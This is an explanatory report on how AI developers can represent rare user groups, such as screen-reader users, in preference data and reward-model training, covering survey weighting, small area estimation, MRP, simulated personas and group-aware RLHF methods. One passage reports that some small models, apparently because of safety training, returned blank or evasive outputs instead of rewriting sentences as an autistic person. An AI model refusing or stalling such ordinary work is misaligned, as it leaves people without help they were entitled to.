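Some of the Soft Panel's small, two-point gain may come from how it treats raters who made many comparisons, rather than from the demographic weights. The unweighted model gives these raters more influence, while the Soft Panel gives equal influence to raters with the same chance of selection.

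GPT-5.2 both wrote the questions and judged the answers. Its five rankings for each question agreed quite well, which shows that it was consistent but not that people would agree with it. The confidence intervals don't account for the lottery that selected the panel, and another draw could have produced a panel whose model did better or worse.

DemPO has not been tested on disability, because PRISM did not ask about it. Adding a quota for screen-reader users wouldn't help them much. Sana and colleagues let each group's share vary by 10% of its target, so a 1% group would need between 1.3 and 1.6 of the 145 places, which would have to be rounded to one or two. If PRISM included 14 screen-reader users, the Hard Panel would discard the choices of at least 12 of them. The Soft Panel would keep all 14, but together they would have only about 1% of the vote.

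### Members who don't take part

Weighting uses the group members who take part as substitutes for those who don't. Sarig and colleagues state that this assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the chance of taking part doesn't depend on the answer they would give. Everyone must also have some chance of taking part, so weighting can't represent people who can't use the rating page at all.

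In 1936, the US magazine *Literary Digest* received about 2.4 million replies to an election poll and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, who won with 62% of the vote. Sarig and colleagues cite research attributing the error mainly to who replied, because people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more willing to return the form. Weighting the replies by age or income would not have corrected for differences in willingness to reply among people of the same age and income. Song and Hong cite a more recent simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the bias.

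Screen-reader users differ in ways that matter for preference data. *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026), from the accessibility organisation WebAIM, covers 1,780 volunteers. About 58% called themselves advanced users and only 3% beginners. To find information on a long page, 72% of the advanced users would start with the headings, compared with 41% of the beginners. If the true mix were 30% advanced, 40% intermediate and 30% beginner, about 60% of all screen-reader users would start with the headings, compared with 68% in the survey. Giving every respondent the same weight, however large, would leave the figure at 68%.

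A developer could weight members by experience too, but it would need to know how many beginners there are, and WebAIM warns that its sample may not be representative. Little and Vartivarian show that weighting removes the bias completely if respondents are a random sample of everyone in their category, but beginners who finish an online survey are probably more confident than those who give up.

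If that condition fails, weighting can make an estimate worse. In the earlier example, 48% of screen-reader users prefer a bare list of keystrokes, and experts are 20% of the group but half of the recruits. Suppose 80% of the recruited experts prefer the bare list, the same as among all experts, but only 30% of the recruited non-experts do, compared with 40% of all non-experts. The unweighted estimate is 55%. Weighting experts down to 20% gives 40%, which is slightly further from the true 48%.

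The developer can at least work out how wrong its estimate could be. Suppose 80% of members answer the screening question and 60% of those accept the work, so 48% of members take part. If 10% of the participants choose the table, the share of all members who prefer it must lie between 5% and 57%. The upper figure would require every member who didn't take part to prefer the table, which is very unlikely, but weighting the data cannot rule it out.

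To narrow the range, the developer has to hear from some of the people who didn't take part. It could pick 50 of them at random and offer higher pay, a telephone interview or a more accessible page. If all 50 agreed and 20% of them chose the table, the estimate for the whole group would be 0.48 × 10% + 0.52 × 20%, or about 15%. If most of the 50 refused again, the range would stay almost as wide.

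## Estimating a small group's preferences from few or no responses

Weighting a small group's labels doesn't add any labels, so labels from ten members are still too few for a precise estimate. Survey statisticians have the same problem with towns and ethnic groups that contribute a handful of people to a national survey. They use small area estimation, which combines the group's few answers with a prediction based on everyone else's. According to *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026), they also use it for groups with no respondents.

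If members mostly resemble other people, this makes the estimate much more precise. If they don't, it can replace their preference with the majority's.

### The Fay-Herriot compromise

The best-known method comes from a 1979 paper by the statisticians Fay and Herriot. It uses partial pooling, a compromise between the group's own data and the pattern in other groups:

estimate = g × group's own figure + (1 − g) × prediction

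g = between-group variance / (between-group variance + sampling variance)

The sampling variance measures how much the group's own figure would vary if the developer sampled different members. The between-group variance measures how far groups' true values typically lie from their predictions. The group's own figure gets little weight when its sampling variance is large compared with the between-group variance.

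For preferences, the calculation works better on the log-odds scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is also the scale of a reward model's score gaps. In the running example, the members' own figure for the table of options is −2.2, meaning that 10% choose it over the keyboard steps, and the prediction from other raters is 0.85, or 70%. Suppose the between-group variance is 0.1. With a sampling variance of 0.5, g is 0.1 / 0.6, or one-sixth, and the estimate is

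1/6 × (−2.2) + 5/6 × 0.85 = 0.34

or 58%. Nine in ten members chose the keyboard steps, yet the developer would conclude that most prefer the table. With a sampling variance of 0.05, g is two-thirds and the estimate is −1.18, or 23%.

The sampling variance is roughly 1 / (n × p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of labels, each from a different member. When p is 10%, about 22 labels give a variance of 0.5, and about 222 give a variance of 0.05.

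| Labels from members | Sampling variance | Estimated preference for the table, between-group variance 0.1 | Same, between-group variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 65% | 36% |
| 22 | 0.50 | 58% | 23% |
| 50 | 0.22 | 48% | 16% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 36% | 13% |
| 222 | 0.05 | 23% | 11% |
| 400 | 0.03 | 18% | 11% |

With a between-group variance of 0.1, the developer needs about 43 labels before the estimate favours the keyboard steps at all.

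Statisticians accept this risk because the compromise is more accurate on average. If the groups' true values vary around their predictions with a variance of 0.1, and each group's own figure has a sampling variance of 0.5, the compromise cuts the expected squared error from 0.5 to 0.08. *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012) reviews cases where such estimates were more accurate than direct ones, including corrections for people the US census had missed and the median income of four-person families in each state.

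But screen-reader users are not a typical group in this example. Their true value lies 3.05 below the prediction, almost ten times the standard deviation of 0.32 assumed in the formula. For them, the compromise has an expected squared error of about 6.5, 13 times the error from using their own 22 labels alone.

### Where the variances come from

A developer has to estimate the between-group variance from the groups in the data. If those groups are age bands, regions and genders, they may largely agree about the layout of instructions. An estimate of 0.1 could then be good for them but useless for a group that can't see the layout.

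Including screen-reader users in the calculation helps them but makes pooling less useful for everyone else. If 19 groups have a variance of 0.1, adding screen-reader users as the twentieth raises the overall variance to almost 0.6. According to *A two-component normal mixture alternative to the Fay-Herriot model* (2015), a few such outliers can leave practically no pooling for any group. The paper's model uses a mixture of two normal distributions, so the unusual groups can follow a different one from the rest.

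The sampling variance is also a problem. The Fay-Herriot model treats it as known, but in practice statisticians estimate it from the same small sample, as Sugasawa, Tamae and Kubokawa (2015) point out in *Bayesian Estimators for Small Area Models Shrinking Both Means and Variances*. With ten labels, there is a 35% chance that all ten members choose the keyboard steps, which makes the log-odds infinite. A common fix is to add half a vote to each side. But then the estimated preference for the table is higher after a unanimous vote for the keyboard steps (66%) than after a vote of nine out of ten (63%). The unanimous group's figure is more extreme, but its estimated variance is so much larger that the formula gives it almost no weight. Sugasawa and colleagues pool the variances across groups as well as the averages, which should make such reversals less likely.

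### Predictors that explain the difference

In the full Fay-Herriot model, the prediction comes from a regression on the groups' characteristics instead of everyone's average. For instructions, a developer could record whether a group's members listen to answers and whether they can use a mouse. People who use only a keyboard because of a motor impairment may also be unable to follow "click the gear icon", so their choices are a much better guide to what screen-reader users want than the average rater's. If these characteristics changed the prediction from 0.85 to −1.5, the same 22 labels would give an estimate of −1.6, or 17% for the table. The prediction would still have five-sixths of the weight, but its sign would now be correct.

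Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, found that good predictors matter more than pooling itself. In one test, they estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of benchmark task from a tenth of the questions. Pooling without predictors barely reduced the error. The error fell by 28% when they pooled related tasks and also used a predictor, the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly.

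In another test, they used the satisfaction ratings in PRISM to estimate average satisfaction for 63 combinations of language model and conversation type. For the quarter of combinations with the least precise estimates, their method cut the average width of the 95% interval from 15 to 7 points on PRISM's 100-point scale. These combinations aren't groups of people, so the result doesn't show that pooling would work as well for disabled raters.

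Kawano and colleagues also propose choosing between methods by repeatedly holding out part of the sample. In their PRISM example, this ranked seven methods in the correct order. But they weighted each combination's error by its share of the traffic. If a developer did the same for groups of users, a 1% group's error would get about 1% of the weight in judging whether pooling was working, so the developer should check that group's error separately.

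If the data includes no members of the group, g is zero and the estimate is just the prediction. Small area estimation then substitutes a guess for the missing data. The guess may be good if the developer knows why the group differs, but without suitable predictors it will be 70% for the table, the same as for everyone else. Training a reward model that shares most of its parameters across groups produces a similar compromise, though nobody sets g explicitly.

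### Multilevel regression and post-stratification

Post-stratification alone fails when many categories have no responses. Multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP) first uses partial pooling to estimate a preference for every combination of characteristics, including those with no responses. It then weights each estimate by that combination's share of the population.

*Know your population and know your model* (Kennedy and Gelman, 2019) explains pooling with test scores from several schools. Without pooling, each school's estimate is its own pupils' average score, while full pooling gives every school the same estimate. A multilevel model produces estimates between these two and learns from the data how much the schools differ. For preferences, the regression usually predicts each person's choice directly on the log-odds scale, which avoids the problem with unanimous groups.

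Suppose the regression finds that using a screen reader lowers the log-odds of choosing the table by 3.05 and that being 65 or over raises them by 0.4. If the figure for younger people who don't use a screen reader is 0.85, the estimate for older screen-reader users is

0.85 − 3.05 + 0.40 = −1.80

or 14%, even if the developer has recruited none. Thousands of sighted raters supplied the age effect, and younger members supplied the effect of screen readers.

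The second step combines the estimates. Gao, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors*, write it as

group's preference = Σ N × θ / Σ N

where N is the number of people in each combination, θ is their estimated preference, and the sums run over the combinations that make up the group. If 40% of screen-reader users are 65 or over, the group's estimated preference for the table is 0.4 × 14% + 0.6 × 10%, or about 12%.

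This assumes that age has the same effect on screen-reader users as on everyone else. But many older members may have lost their sight recently and know few keyboard commands. If half of them prefer the table, the correct figure is 26%. A developer could let the effect of age differ for screen-reader users, but would need older members' choices to measure the difference. Kennedy and Gelman make the same point about psychology experiments on undergraduates, which can't reveal an effect that occurs only in elderly people. They also doubt that MRP would add much to a sample of about 50, because the results would be very noisy or depend heavily on the researcher's prior assumptions.

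MRP also needs the population count for each combination, which is a serious obstacle for groups that official statistics don't count. A census may give the number of women over 65 in a region but not how many of them use screen readers. When a census is missing or out of date, *Small Area Estimation of General Indicators in Off-Census Years* (2025) takes the counts from a second, larger survey and adds that survey's uncertainty to the margin of error. A developer that screened 40,000 people to find 400 members could use its own screening data this way. If 40% of those 400 were 65 or over, the margin of error on that share would be about 5 points, provided the people screened were a random sample of users.

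Gao and colleagues improve the pooling by using the order of categories. Their model pulls the estimate for the oldest age group towards that of the next oldest, rather than towards the average of all ages. In simulations where the survey didn't properly represent people aged 61 to 80, this gave less biased estimates than ordinary MRP. Disability surveys also have ordered categories. People who "cannot see at all" probably have more in common with those who have "a lot of difficulty" seeing than with those who have none, so a developer with few blind raters could pool them most strongly with raters who have a lot of difficulty.

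None of this corrects the bias that arises when members decide whether to give feedback based on how good the answer was. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in which dissatisfied users were up to 30 times as likely to respond. Their statistical models pooled information across topics and weighted the topics by how common they were. Without outside information about response rates, every version's estimate of the share of satisfactory answers was off by 22 to 33 percentage points. When that information was included, the best version was off by 4 to 13 points.

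Very different situations can produce the same ratings. If 1,000 conversations yield 12 thumbs-ups and 28 thumbs-downs, perhaps 80% of users were satisfied but only 1.5% of them responded, compared with 14% of the dissatisfied. Or perhaps 30% were satisfied and everyone was equally likely to respond. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that operators can get the information they need from the feedback itself, but the counts are identical in both cases, so the developer would have to ask some of the users who didn't respond what they thought.

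### The closest application to AI preferences

HUMAINE, a project run by the research platform Prolific, comes closest to applying MRP to preferences between AI answers. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain from 22 overlapping groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed language models. After at least three turns, they said which model was better overall and on each of four qualities, or called it a tie.

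The analysis uses a Bradley-Terry-Davidson model, a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties:

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

Here ν controls how common ties are, and η is A's advantage over B for that rater, which is the difference between the two models' general skill plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Partial pooling keeps an adjustment small unless the data clearly support a large one. Petrova and colleagues then weight the adjustments by each group's share in the census to get a ranking for the population.

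Age produced the most disagreement. A model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Ranks exaggerate some of these differences, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and could swap places after a tiny change in skill. But that applies to all three characteristics, so age probably matters most of the three.

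Disability isn't one of the participant characteristics in HUMAINE, and Petrova and colleagues don't list it among those they might add (gender, education and socioeconomic status). If 1% of participants used screen readers, that would be about 234 people, but the analysis can't separate their choices from anyone else's. HUMAINE also only ranks finished models and doesn't train any.

If a rare group such as screen-reader users were added to the same analysis with only a few dozen comparisons, its published ranking would look much like everyone else's. Under the model's prior, a typical adjustment turns an even contest into roughly 52 to 48. The existing groups each supplied at least 1,848 comparisons, enough to outweigh that prior, but a few dozen would hardly change the estimate.

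### Language models as substitute members

Because members of a small group are hard to find, a developer may ask a language model to answer as one. This kind of prompting didn't help most of the reward models Elle tested, but language models that write out their answers could do better, and researchers have compared many of these models' answers with those of real people.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. They found that models can misportray a group and make its members seem more alike than they are. Those models are now old, but later studies have found similar problems.

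The most direct test of whether a model can predict a particular person's answers is in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). They used a Dutch panel that surveys the same people repeatedly. They gave language models (GPT 5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) information collected before 2023 about each of 500 people and asked the models to predict that person's later answers.

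| Information about the person | Later answers predicted exactly |
|---|---|
| None (GPT 5.4 only) | 48% |
| 34 background facts, such as age and household | 49–52% |
| Background facts and a summary of earlier answers | 50–53% |
| The same, plus the most relevant earlier answers | 51–54% |

Knowing a great deal about someone therefore improved the predictions by at most 6 percentage points. The personas, which simulated these people, were better at reproducing how answers were distributed across the whole sample. They did worst for people with unusual patterns of answers, on questions that divided people, and on subjects that depend on personal experience. All three difficulties may well arise in predicting what a rare group needs.

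Jia and colleagues found that personas were similarly accurate across genders, age groups and types of household, but they didn't compare disabled and non-disabled people. They also grouped people with similar answers into clusters, and the clusters of personas had almost nothing in common with the clusters of real people. A developer therefore couldn't rely on personas to discover, for example, that experts and beginners want different instructions. The most accurate personas also need a record of each person's earlier answers, so a developer would still have to recruit members of the group.

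Preference data consist of choices between two options. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) tested language models on such choices in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*. They took real choices between pairs of policy proposals, 20 from each of 1,991 Chileans, 843 French people and 434 Brazilians. They then told the models each person's age, sex and political position and had the models choose between the same pairs.

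On Chilean choices held back for testing, the models agreed with the real person 53% to 61% of the time. Always picking the proposal that was more popular in the earlier choices matched the real person 68% of the time. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed 12% to 31% of the models' choices. On a map that placed everyone according to their choices, the simulated people's positions varied only 0.4% to 10.5% as much as the real people's.

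Some of this narrowness comes from the design, because three facts about a person can't explain much of how people's views vary. The models were also fairly small, with downloadable weights, and larger models might do better. But a developer that asks a model to answer as "a screen-reader user" gives it even less information. If 70% of real members prefer one answer, nearly all the simulated members might choose it, and generating more of them wouldn't correct the error.

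The evidence on disability is thinner. In *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026) had ten models rewrite Reddit sentences about autism, once as an autistic person and once as a neurotypical (non-autistic) one. The autistic versions shared slightly fewer words with the originals than the neurotypical versions did, but kept the meaning equally well. More seriously, several models didn't do the task. One often wrote only "Rewritten Sentence:" for the autistic version, although it paraphrased the sentence normally for the neurotypical one. Others described how they would rewrite the sentence, and one invented content that fitted a stereotype.

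Rizvi and colleagues attribute these failures to safety training, but they didn't compare the same models before and after it. All ten models were small, with at most 20 billion parameters, and today's leading models would probably not return a blank. Mistakes about the autistic community may be more persistent. One sentence in the study was a question about whether "autism speak" used to be good. The two autistic annotators recognised this as a question about Autism Speaks, an American charity, but one model interpreted it as a question about how autistic people talk. With two annotators and 15 sentences, this part of the study is too small to show how common such mistakes are.

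Simulated users also seem to be poor substitutes for real users in longer tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares them with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who asked an AI agent to carry out a series of requests, and concludes that the simulated users are unreliable.

### Piloting, testing and correcting

Simulated members can still be useful before real members take part. Jia and colleagues recommend personas for designing surveys and testing early drafts. A developer could have a model check a draft rating task for problems such as an ambiguous question, a missing "neither is usable" button or a pair of answers that differ only in length. A person can check each problem the model finds, so a false alarm does little harm. Even if the model finds none, the developer still has to try the task with a few real members.

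*NeuroDivSim* (2026), which describes a tool for interface designers, takes a similar approach. It cites evidence that exercises in which people pretend to be disabled can lower their opinion of disabled people's abilities. The tool therefore lists its assumptions about how someone might use an interface, rather than speaking as a neurodivergent person. Designers can edit these assumptions and see how the results change. A real member of the group can easily correct an assumption such as "this user moves between headings", but has nothing to check in an invented member's preference.

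A developer can check whether instructions work by running the software instead of simulating the person. *ScreenAudit* (2025) notes that language models can guess how an app will behave for people with different abilities but can't test it by themselves. Its system operates mobile apps through a real screen reader and gives the output to a language model to look for errors. The same approach could catch an invented keyboard shortcut before it wastes any member's time, but it wouldn't show whether members find the instructions tiresome to listen to.

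A developer can also use a model's predictions to make real members' answers go further, through a method called prediction-powered inference. The developer has the model predict members' choices for a large set of comparisons, has members judge a random sample of them, and then calculates

estimate = average prediction for all comparisons + average of (real choice − prediction) in the sample

Suppose an AI judge predicts that members will choose the table in 35% of 10,000 comparisons. In the 400 of these that members have judged, it predicted 36%, but they chose the table in only 10%. The corrected estimate is 35% + (10% − 36%), or 9%. The correction removes the judge's large error, but its predictions improve the estimate only to the extent that they track how members' choices vary from one comparison to another.

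Supplementing real responses with predictions usually helps only a little. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) tested this on 83 questions from two large US surveys, using census data on millions of other people. Statistical models trained on survey answers improved the precision of estimated averages as much as adding 7% to 12% more respondents would. With language models the gain was under 3%, so 400 members would give about the same precision as 411 without predictions. In Kawano and colleagues' PRISM test, an AI judge's predictions helped as much as about 7% more labels would, and adding simple facts such as response length raised this to about 36%.

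Language models are most useful when a question is new and there are no answers to train on. In Wei and Zhu's example, GPT-5-mini predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 such ratings. But Wei and Zhu warn that the correction becomes unstable for very small groups. In the example above, its margin of error would be about 3 points if 400 members gave one label each, but about 19 points if only ten did, however many predictions the AI judge made.

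## Training the model so that the group's preferences count

A rare group can still be outvoted after developers recruit more of its members, offer them better answers and weight the labels. If the same reward applies to everyone and the prompt doesn't show who is asking, the table of options still scores higher than the keyboard steps.

To make the group's preferences count, the developer can train the model towards a different goal, such as raising the reward of whichever group is worst off. The developer can also let the model's answer depend on who is asking.

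### A reward for each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved that a single reward can't fit a group whose preferences differ from everyone else's:

distance between the single reward and the group's own reward ≥ ε × (1 − s) / (4D)

Here s is the group's share of the labels, ε measures how much its choices differ from other people's, and D limits the size of the numbers that represent an answer. In the running example, ε is the difference between 70% and 10%, or 0.6. At a 1% share, ε × (1 − s) is 0.594, the difference between members' 10% and the pooled 69.4%. At a 20% share it is still 0.48. A second theorem gives the resulting minimum shortfall in the reward the group gets from the trained language model.

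Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it applies only when the reward can't depend on who is asking. Their own solution is still partly subject to it, because any model that answers everyone the same way will give at least one of two disagreeing groups worse results than the best that group could get.

Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, first learns a separate reward for each group. If the developer doesn't know the groups, an algorithm starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each model on its assigned raters and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. Next, the developer trains one language model to maximise

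(lowest average reward of any group) − τ × (Kullback-Leibler divergence)

At each step, the program finds the group with the lowest average reward and changes the language model to raise that reward. This follows the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences. Under this rule, a society should maximise the welfare of whoever has the least.

In a small test, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. This was an easy case, because one review can satisfy both groups.

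In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 70% of one group's choices. This fell to 49% when the other group was twice as large, and to 42% when it was ten times as large. A group can therefore be badly outvoted long before its share falls to 1%.

The evidence for the remedy is weaker. MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned its rewards from equal numbers of users in each group. Its win rates were 1 to 8 percentage points higher than those of a single reward trained on an equal split, but each win rate came from only 50 prompts and had a standard error of about 7 points.

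Finding the groups automatically would also be much harder for a rare group. If ten of 1,000 raters use screen readers and the developer asks for two groups, the algorithm will probably separate people who like long answers from people who like short ones, because that difference explains more choices. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, using 60 simulated raters in three equal groups. Even then, the clusters only partly matched the true groups, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Separate rewards raised accuracy from 47% to 68%, but the study didn't test whether they help a minority, since the groups were the same size.

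Another approach keeps one reward or policy but changes the weights during training. *RLHF* (2025), a survey of alignment methods, describes a version for DPO that minimises the largest weighted loss:

minimise over models, maximise over weights: Σ w × (group's average loss)

The weights w add up to 1, and the algorithm raises them for groups with a high loss. The full formula also has a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the running example, the two groups' losses are equal when the model gives the table a 50% chance of winning. To reach that point, the algorithm must give members a third of the total weight, the same share that produced a tie in the first section. Group-robust training would therefore arrive at the fiftyfold weight without anyone having to set it, but the keyboard steps would only tie with the table.

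### Sharing what the groups have in common

A separate reward keeps a group from being outvoted but leaves it with too little data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated the film-review test with different minority shares. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as the minority's share fell, and the two groups came close to parity only when that share reached about 20%.

That 20% applies to this experiment and isn't a general threshold. According to the error bound quoted in the paper, the error depends on how many labels a group has, not its share of all labels. If 400 screen-reader users made 50 comparisons each, a developer would have 20,000 labels from a group that makes up 1% of users.

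SharedRep-RLHF assumes that groups care about the same features of an answer in different proportions. With K shared features, its reward is

score for a group = φ · (w₁b₁ + … + w_K b_K)

where φ is the list of numbers representing the prompt and answer. The program learns the features b from everyone's labels, and each group has its own mixing weights w, which are never negative and add up to 1. With two features, a group needs only one number of its own, instead of the hundreds needed for a separate reward.

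Mukherjee and colleagues derive an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the whole dataset's size instead of the group's. For a group with 500 of 50,000 labels, this would make the bound about ten times smaller. An improvement of that size is plausible for the shared features but not for the mixing weights. If a group supplied no labels, its weights could not be learned from other people's choices. Sharing features also helps less with needs that few other people have. For example, sighted raters' choices contain hardly any information about whether instructions work without a mouse.

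In the experiments, programs supplied the preferences, and the two groups in each pair wanted some of the same things. For film reviews, the majority wanted short texts, while the minority mainly wanted positive texts but also preferred them short. For maths problems, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority also wanted brevity and the minority wanted guiding questions. The table shows how well each method satisfied the minority's preferences.

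| Minority's share | Reviews: MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews: SharedRep-RLHF | Maths: MaxMin-RLHF | Maths: SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

With the true rewards, the minority scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on maths. SharedRep-RLHF did better than MaxMin-RLHF at every minority share up to 10%, but MaxMin-RLHF did better on maths at 15% and 20%. Oddly, MaxMin-RLHF's maths score for the minority was higher at 1% than at 5%, and SharedRep-RLHF's fell as the minority grew from 10% to 20%. The published margins of error are too small to explain this, so they probably leave out variation between training runs.

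The extended version (2025) of the paper also reports the majority's scores. On reviews with a 1% minority, these were 0.45 under MaxMin-RLHF and 0.69 under SharedRep-RLHF, compared with 0.85 when the true rewards were known. A badly estimated minority reward can therefore hurt both groups.

SharedRep-RLHF also has drawbacks. In a third test, on dialogue, the majority was the worse-off group. With a 1% minority, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score from −0.04 to 0.02 but lowered the majority's from −0.12 to −0.33, which is a worse result under the worst-off rule.

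### Learning from specialists

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, aim for a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that helps at least one group and harms none. They first train a reward model on everyone's labels, then continue training copies of it on each minority group's labels to create specialists. A final model learns from the raters' choices and from the specialists:

loss = α × (−ln P) + (1 − α) × [−Q ln P − (1 − Q) ln(1 − P)]

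P is the final model's probability for the answer the rater preferred, and Q is the probability for the same answer from the specialist for that rater's group. For the majority, the original model acts as the specialist. The second part of the loss is smallest when P equals Q.

The final model also receives an identifier for the user and examples of their earlier choices. It doesn't need a group label after training, but without some information about the user it would learn an average of the specialists, and the majority's preferences would again outweigh the minority's.

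Zhao and colleagues tested PAFO on two sets of simulated users. The first had 100 users, and the minority was the 15 with the least common preferences. The second had 500 users, with 5% in each of three minority styles. The table gives the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly.

| Training method | Set 1: minority | Set 1: majority | Set 2: minority | Set 2: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
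| One reward for everyone | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Personalised reward | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Personalised, with extra weight for minorities | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |

Most of the gain over a single reward came from personalisation. In the first set, PAFO made only five more correct predictions than extra weighting (225 versus 220 out of 300). The comparison is also slightly unfair to weighting, because Zhao and colleagues tried only weights from 1.1 to 1.3.

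The last row matters most for a rare group. PAFO kept only about 30% to 40% of what the minority gained from a specialist. A user willing to say what they need could get the specialist's scores without any loss to the majority.

Li and colleagues, whose audit compared reward models' agreement with different groups, also proposed a correction, called FaRM. It starts with a finished reward model and pairs of answers that represent different groups' perspectives, then minimises

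loss = (1 − λ) × average of (r₁ − r₂)² + λ × (squared change in the model's parameters)

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers. The first part pushes the scores together, and the second limits how much the model changes. FaRM needs group labels for answers, not for raters.

The average gap between the best- and worst-served groups' agreement rates fell from 5.9 to 3.4 percentage points in the first of the two models tested and from 5.5 to 3.1 in the second. But the first model lost 3 to 6 points on four general tests of reward models, and the second lost 5 to 11. Li and colleagues report that agreement rose for under-served groups and fell slightly for some well-served ones. Part of the narrowing may reflect lower accuracy, since a model that scored at random would agree with every group half the time.

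Equal scores make sense when two answers express different opinions that deserve the same respect, but not when only one of the answers works.

### Letting the answer depend on the user

If a model can adapt its answers to the user's group, it doesn't have to trade off one group's preferences against another's. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a simple example with two equally common types of user and two answers, each liked by only one type. Any fixed mix of answers satisfies people half the time on average, but a model that adapts to each user's type can satisfy everyone.

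The GLHF method uses information such as custom instructions, settings and saved memories to tell which groups a user belongs to. It keeps a mix of answers for each group, combines the mixes for all of a user's groups, and updates them after each comparison. Combining the mixes is useful because people belong to several groups at once, and ten overlapping groups could produce 1,024 combinations, far too many to learn separately.

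Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on people's ratings of four coffees. On average, the worst-served group got about 93% of the satisfaction it would have got from its best fixed mix, compared with about 78% under Nash learning from human feedback, which gives everyone the same mix. The method works best when a group's members mostly want the same thing, which is another reason to group people by screen-reader use instead of disability.

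GLHF also guarantees that no fixed mix would beat its answers by more than a certain margin within any group. The margin is the share of comparisons won minus the share lost. The guaranteed limit shrinks with the square root of the number of group members in the data, so it is at least ten times as large for a 1% group as for all users. With two answers, two groups, one comparison per person and 95% confidence, the limit for 400 members is about 1.26, which guarantees nothing because no margin can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.2, or 60% against 40%, would take about 13,000 members. Actual performance may be much better than this worst case, but a developer would have to test it.

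The NDBench results suggest that naming the user's condition may not help unless the model has learned what the condition implies, so the developer still needs labels from members of the group or an explicit rule.

Latent-preference models estimate what a person wants from a few earlier choices, without using information about group membership. Variational Preference Learning compresses a person's choices into a short list of numbers, which the reward model takes as input. Group Preference Optimization trains a model on data from many people so that it can adapt to someone new from a few examples. In Zhao and colleagues' first test, these methods correctly predicted 50% and 34% of the minority's choices, respectively, compared with 57% for a single reward. The team was promoting a rival method and used simulated users, but the results suggest that personalisation can also favour common preferences.

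Inferring membership this way is harder when the group is rare. In the running example, members choose the keyboard steps 90% of the time and other people 30%, so each choice of the steps triples the odds that someone is a member. If the choices are independent and the odds start at 1 to 99, the probability of membership is 21% after three such choices, 45% after four and 96% after seven.

The model may not need to identify group membership with certainty, though. Someone who has chosen keyboard steps four times probably wants them again, whether or not they use a screen reader. Membership matters when the model has to predict something the person's choices haven't yet shown, such as whether they can read a screenshot.

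### Disclosure, guessing or a shared default

The methods need different information about people.

| Method | Needed during training | Needed when answering |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | Each rater's group, or many choices by each rater | Nothing |
| SharedRep-RLHF | Each rater's group | Nothing |
| Group-robust DPO | Each rater's group | Nothing |
| PAFO | Each rater's group | The user's identity and some earlier choices |
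| FaRM | The group each answer represents | Nothing |
| GLHF | Each rater's groups | The user's groups |

Asking ordinary users for a group label is harder to justify than asking paid raters, because the burden falls on the people the default serves badly. They have to find the setting and trust the company with the information. If 60% of screen-reader users save the setting and the table remains the default, the other 40% still get the table.

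A user can reveal less by saving a preference, such as "Give me keyboard steps", than by naming a condition, such as "I am blind". The same preference also suits a person with a wrist injury, but it may still count as health data in the EU.

Guessing whether a user is blind saves them effort but takes away their choice about what to reveal. Wrong guesses also harm blind users far more than sighted ones, so a developer that guesses should switch to keyboard steps well before it is sure the user is blind, and should let people correct the guess.

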